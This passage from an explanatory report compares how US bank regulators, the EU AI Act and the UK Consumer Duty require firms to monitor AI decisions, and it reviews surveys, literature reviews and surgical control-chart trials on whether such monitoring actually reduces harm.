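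Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, has written monitoring duties into law through its AI Act. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that scores people's creditworthiness, prices their life or health insurance, or helps decide who receives public benefits. A shop's refund agent isn't classed as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

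Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Suppose a vendor sells a credit score to 40 banks, and each bank has 50 borrowers with an unusual kind of income. No single bank has enough of these borrowers to notice that the score treats them badly. The vendor could combine the records of all 2,000, but only if the banks share their repayment data, and Article 72 refers to data that deployers (here, the banks) "may" provide.

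Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be too short for a loan, because a lender that kept only the minimum could no longer reconstruct its decision if the borrower defaulted a year later.

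Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are failures that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities once it has established a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

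This threshold is much higher than an acceptance limit. If a faulty data feed causes a credit model to wrongly refuse 300 people, and the errors are unrelated to any protected characteristic, the lender may have no serious incident to report. If the same fault mainly affected one ethnic group, the refusals could breach anti-discrimination law. The reporting deadline runs from the day the firm becomes aware of the incident. A firm that never compares refusals between groups may never become aware, so the duty to collect data under Article 72 matters more than the deadline.

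Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device.

| Duty | Where it stands in the Act | When it takes effect |
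|---|---|---|
| Deployers monitor high-risk systems (Article 26) | Among the postponed sections | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Providers monitor them (Article 72) | Outside the postponed sections | In practice, on the same dates |
| Providers report serious incidents (Article 73) | Outside the postponed sections | In practice, on the same dates |
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents (Article 55) | A separate chapter | Since August 2, 2025 |

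The second and third rows show why commentaries differ. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems has been postponed. The most natural reading is that Articles 72 and 73 oblige nobody until the definition applies, but a tracker that goes by article number can list them as in force since August 2026.

Even then, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the Act only after a significant change in its design, although public authorities have a final deadline in 2030. A bank could therefore use a credit-scoring model from 2026 for years without having to meet these duties. The exemption may also discourage the bank from replacing the model with a better one.

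### The Consumer Duty

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has a Consumer Duty that requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It doesn't mention AI, but it applies however a firm makes its decisions.

The FCA divides outcomes into four areas: whether products suit the people who buy them, whether the price is fair value, whether customers understand what they are told, and whether they get the support they need. Firms must regularly monitor what customers experience in these areas and whether some groups, such as people in vulnerable circumstances, get worse results. The board must review the findings at least once a year. If a firm caused customers harm that it could have foreseen, it must put it right,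 with compensation where appropriate.

The FCA doesn't prescribe particular measures. Its guidance suggests sources such as complaints and their causes, cancellations, rejected claims, waiting times, staff feedback, and tests of whether people understand a letter. For an insurer whose AI agent handles claims, this means monitoring more than the agent's decisions. Suppose 10,000 customers start a claim and 800 give up before the agent decides anything. Of the 1,000 who have told the insurer about a disability or another difficulty, 240 (24%) give up, compared with 560 (6%) of the other 9,000. The agent's decisions could all be right, and a reviewer who read only decided claims would miss this gap. Under the Duty, the insurer has to look for it and explain it.

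The Duty covers only retail financial services, so the retailer's refunds fall outside it. It requires firms to act reasonably but doesn't guarantee every customer a good result. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself. Firms also choose their own measures, so they can pick ones that make them look good. In 2024, the FCA reviewed how larger insurers were monitoring outcomes and found that some reported whether processes had been completed instead of what customers had received. Firms can therefore treat a duty to measure outcomes as paperwork too, unless the supervisor reads their reports and objects.

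### Which regimes require evidence of outcomes

| Regime | Binding? | What the firm examines | Evidence of real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No | Whether a model's outputs match later events | Recommended, but not for generative or agentic AI |
| Bulletin 2026-54 (national banks) | No | Whatever suits the risk, including rare harmful events | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | Yes, once they take effect | Whether a high-risk system operates as it should and still meets the Act's requirements | Performance data required, but no set measure of what happens to people |
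| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, once it takes effect | Serious incidents | Required only after serious harm |
| Consumer Duty (UK) | Yes | What customers experience, overall and by group | Required |

A binding rule doesn't necessarily require better evidence than a voluntary one. A bank that follows SR 26-2, which is voluntary, will compare its predictions with actual defaults, while a deployer can satisfy much of Article 26, which is binding, by following the vendor's manual and keeping logs. Of these regimes, only the Consumer Duty requires firms to find out how customers in general fared, and it lets them choose the method.

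Evidence of outcomes also has to cover whoever a rule is meant to protect. Banks use outcomes analysis mostly to protect themselves from bad loans, whereas the Consumer Duty is meant to protect customers. A model that refused too many good applicants could easily pass a bank's outcomes analysis but cause the firm trouble under the Consumer Duty, for example if it turned away existing customers who needed to refinance a debt.

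### Flexible principles or fixed duties

Supporters of flexible principles argue that fixed rules would be out of date before they took effect. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives this as the likely reason the agencies excluded generative AI, and adds that the new guidance takes account of the risk of not using models. The OCC calls its framework a living document and stresses that banks differ. It also wants AI to be available to all the banks it supervises "rather than only a few", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Detailed rules burden small banks most because they have few compliance staff. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

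Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The FCA plans no special rules for AI because it considers the Consumer Duty and its other existing rules sufficient.

Those who want firmer duties reply that principles protect nobody if firms are free to ignore them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise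 banks. That request concerned AI-related threats more broadly, but any flexible supervision depends on examiners who can object. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happens, and asked the FCA to explain how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

Some critics agree with part of each case. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing down careful projects, and that it was right to stop. But it objects that the agencies put nothing in its place, even though examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents. Banks then have to guess which answers are good enough. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government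 for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Banks had good reason to treat it as one, and some may treat the new documents the same way. The November framework has since given banks a better idea of the likely questions, but it does not specify which answers are acceptable.

The argument that AI changes too fast for regulation is strongest against rules that prescribe a method. A 2023 law requiring a particular accuracy test for chatbots would be of little use for agents that move money. The argument is much weaker against a duty to keep records and compare decisions with their outcomes, because a lender needs to know which borrowers repaid, whatever technology it uses. Europe's experience supports both sides. The AI Act's monitoring duties are general enough to apply to several generations of models, but they depend on a larger set of detailed requirements. The EU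 postponed both when the technical standards for those requirements weren't ready.

How far a firm can be trusted to choose its own checks depends on whom its errors harm. A bank loses money when borrowers don't repay, so guidance may be enough to get it to check repayment. It has less reason to look for people it should have lent to, or for customers who gave up on a claim, so the case for a binding duty to check those outcomes is much stronger.

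## How good is the evidence that monitoring works?

Supervisors ask firms to monitor AI because they assume that monitoring reduces harm. It does so only if the monitor detects faults and people correct them sooner than they would have without it. Most published tests measure only whether monitors detect faults.

### What the published evaluations cover

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues has the most detailed count. Of its 94 sources, 16 report practitioners' experience and 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Those 78 offer this evidence that the method or tool works:

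| Evidence offered | Academic publications | Other sources, mostly tool websites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources without an evaluation are companies' descriptions of their own products. Sentry, for example, advertises 20–30% faster incident resolution, and Coralogix says more than 4,000 teams use its platform. Wide use doesn't show that a product catches faults. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources come from outside the academic literature.

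The websites make the field look worse than its research is, since a third of the academic publications that present a method tested it in live production. But live tests are probably rarer in the research literature as a whole, because the review left out methods that no practitioner had developed or used, such as those that academics had tried only on benchmarks or in simulations.

Companies ran six of the nine live evaluations and academic researchers ran three. The systems evaluated included Data Sentinel, a platform for validating data, and AlerTiger, which monitors the health of AI models at LinkedIn. Another evaluation covered Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop attempts to get around a language model's safeguards and so are closer to a technical block than to a check on outcomes. One covered a framework for deploying models in public policy.

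Across all the evaluations Naveed and colleagues reviewed, not just the live ones, most measures concern model accuracy, data quality, or operational matters such as response time. Few concern business results or people. Data Sentinel is one of the review's two examples of an evaluation with a business measure, and evaluation by people consists mainly of user feedback. The review treats a monitor's detection rate as direct evidence that it works, and better business results after an alarm as indirect evidence. The indirect evidence should matter more to the retailer, even though better business results are harder to attribute to the monitor.

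### Why the evidence is thin

NIST AI 800-4 helps explain why so few organisations produce better evidence. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into themes.

Five obstacles came up for every kind of monitoring. First, teams lack trusted standards, so they are unsure what to measure and what to do about an anomaly. Second, a company that buys a model can't inspect it, and the supplier often doesn't know how customers use it. Third, new versions arrive faster than people can adapt their checks. Fourth, competition rewards speed, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. The fifth obstacle is the cost of monitoring and of hiring qualified people.

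The fourth obstacle, which affects the evidence most directly, is that companies have good commercial reasons to keep quiet when their monitoring misses a serious fault or catches an embarrassing one. Even willing researchers can struggle to run field studies, and one participant described waiting months for approval.

The workshops and papers also raised basic questions on which there is no consensus:

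| Question | What is unsettled | An example from the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors? | Who is responsible for finding faults and for correcting them | The retailer sees the refunds, but only the supplier knows what it changed in the model |
| What? | Whether existing measures are enough, and whether the scope should depend on risk | Whether an AI feature inside purchased accounting software needs its own checks |
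| When? | Whether to check on a schedule or in response to events | Whether to review extra cases after every change to the agent's instructions |
| How? | Which tests from before launch still apply, and how to combine automated and human checks | How many of the AI judge's grades people should recheck |

Workshops and a literature review can show which problems experts consider important, but not how common those problems are. Rao and colleagues also did not test whether any form of monitoring works.

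### How many organisations monitor

Some of the best figures come from a national survey of American hospitals. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had monitored it after launch.

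A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, reports that a much lower share of hospitals, 58.1%, monitored AI after launch in the same year. The two figures may measure different things. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models than evaluated or monitored at least some. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitors most or all of its predictive AI. The gap could also come from the denominator, since 79% of the 71% of hospitals that use predictive AI is 56% of all hospitals.

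Neither figure shows what the monitoring involved. A hospital could answer yes whether it looks at one model once a year or compares every alert with what happened to the patient. Interviews give a better idea of the practice, though from fewer people. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still at an early stage. A fairly common way to evaluate a system was to go back and compare its results with the radiologists' reports.

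Outside medicine, surveys often rely on people who chose to take part. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let AI agents release software changes after automated checks alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that either allowed this or were working towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure comprises 32% that already allowed it for certain low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were working towards it.

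The August survey had 140 respondents, and the July survey had a different group, so the fall may not reflect a change in the wider market. The question was also about releasing changes, not checking results afterwards, so another answer is more relevant here. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before launch, 61% reported that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. If that rate is close to typical, there are many failures for monitoring to catch, but the survey can't show how many it caught.

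### Trials of monitoring itself

The most direct tests of monitoring come from surgery. They evaluated control charts, the tool the retailer uses to tell real deterioration from chance, but they didn't involve AI.

*Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial involving 155,362 adults who had digestive tract surgery in 40 surgical departments in France. Twenty randomly chosen departments monitored their outcomes with control charts and received regular feedback, while the other 20 carried on as before. Major adverse events, such as repeat operations, fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts, or one fewer event for every 114 patients. The trial tested the charts and feedback together, so it can't show what either would have achieved alone.

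An American trial, reported in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2021), had a less encouraging result. It added control charts to the usual surveillance at 29 community hospitals, in stages and in random order. The charts prompted 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 from the usual surveillance. Infections followed 0.87% of operations with the charts and 0.79% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The goal set in the trial's protocol, *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues, 2020), was fewer infections, so the extra investigations didn't count as success.

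Staff analysed 502 infections after alarms from the charts and found at least two departures from a list of ten best practices in 90% of them. This figure covers only operations that led to an infection, so the same lapses may have been just as common in operations that did not.

The charts in the American trial detected more problems without making patients safer, and the number of patients doesn't fully explain why. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% fewer infections to 30% more, which excludes a benefit as large as the 11% reduction in the odds of an adverse event in France. Staff received feedback in both trials, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. The French surgeons may have changed more in response, or infections may be harder to prevent than the other complications. The American hospitals also already had a surveillance system, which left less room for improvement.

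In a third trial, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) offered some English hospitals training in control charts. Use of the charts rose in those hospitals but also in the comparison hospitals, perhaps because the idea was spreading anyway. The researchers say further work is needed to link the charts to quality and safety.

There is hardly any comparable evidence for AI. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records on what happens to clinical AI after development and found 18 relevant studies, only a few of them about monitoring in live use. They note that trials of monitoring systems are largely absent, even as trials of clinical AI tools multiply. They searched only peer-reviewed work in English, so they would have missed hospitals' internal reports. *Federated artificial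 intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study that tested a monitoring service in simulation, also mentions only a few reports from real operation.

Some of the 18 studies describe monitoring that led to repairs. In one imaging service, staff tracked technical failures and user feedback, changed the rules for routing images to the AI, and replaced a model. In another project, consultants gave cases a second reading and investigated the causes of missed diagnoses. Such reports make it plausible that monitoring helps, but they can't show how many patients would have been harmed without it.

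### Reassurance or prevention

A sceptic could conclude that monitoring mostly reassures people. Organisations can easily count dashboards, reviews and alarms, and a manager who sees a month of normal charts may stop looking. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is. Even a correct warning may achieve nothing. Michigan's fraud system kept running while judges overturned most of the findings that people appealed.

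Defenders reply that the well-known cases are a poor guide to how often monitoring succeeds, because they are the ones where it failed or was missing, while prevented failures leave few traces. If the retailer notices its courier's wrong delivery dates on the third day, about 30 customers get a wrongful refusal and no newspaper reports it. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that monitoring works, because a monitor that detects nothing also leaves few traces until somebody else finds the fault.

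*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues that if AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, a hospital can't rely on reports of harm to reveal the AI's mistakes, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. The article suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

When monitoring does catch a fault, the organisation has a record of it and can try to estimate how much money it saved. The courier fault costs the retailer $2,000 a day. If it would otherwise have lasted until day 60, catching it on day 3 saves $114,000. If a customer complaint would have revealed it on day 5, the saving is $4,000. The retailer knows when it found the fault but has to guess when it would have found it without the chart, and the manager who bought the monitoring system has an incentive to guess the later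 date.

One way to test a monitor that has raised no alarms is to create faults on purpose, as Naveed and colleagues recommend. The retailer could corrupt delivery dates in a copy of its systems, then record whether an alarm goes off, how long it takes and whether staff find the cause. If it plants 20 faults and the monitor catches 6, a month without alarms is little evidence that nothing went wrong. The test can show that a monitor misses faults, but not whether monitoring leaves customers better off, because staff may respond differently to real alarms on a busy day.

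To find out whether monitoring works, researchers would need a randomised trial. They could recruit many companies with similar workflows, let them all keep their usual checks, and add the new monitoring in a randomly chosen half. Randomising whole companies would keep the monitoring from spreading between teams, but it could still spread between companies, as control charts may have done between English hospitals. The researchers couldn't use the companies' own error counts, because better monitoring finds more errors and would make the monitored half look worse. Instead, outside reviewers would grade a random sample of the same size from each company's decisions, without knowing which companies had the new monitoring. Unless someone was in serious danger, they would withhold the results until the end of the trial so that the grading didn't become a form of monitoring itself.

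The researchers would also ask managers in both halves to estimate their own error rates. If monitoring prevents harm, faults should end sooner and customers should get fewer wrong decisions. If it only makes managers more confident, the reviewers will find just as many wrong decisions in both halves. A third group, with the same alarms and a named person who has the authority to stop the workflow, would show whether the problem is a failure to detect faults or a failure to act on them.

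Such a trial would have to be large, because serious faults are rare. Suppose each workflow has one serious fault a year on average, and better monitoring cuts the average duration of a fault from 60 days to 30. If durations vary widely, the researchers would need to follow about 80 workflows in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few retailers have that many workflows, but a company that sells monitoring tools to thousands of teams could run the trial by giving a new alarm to half of its willing customers a year before the rest.
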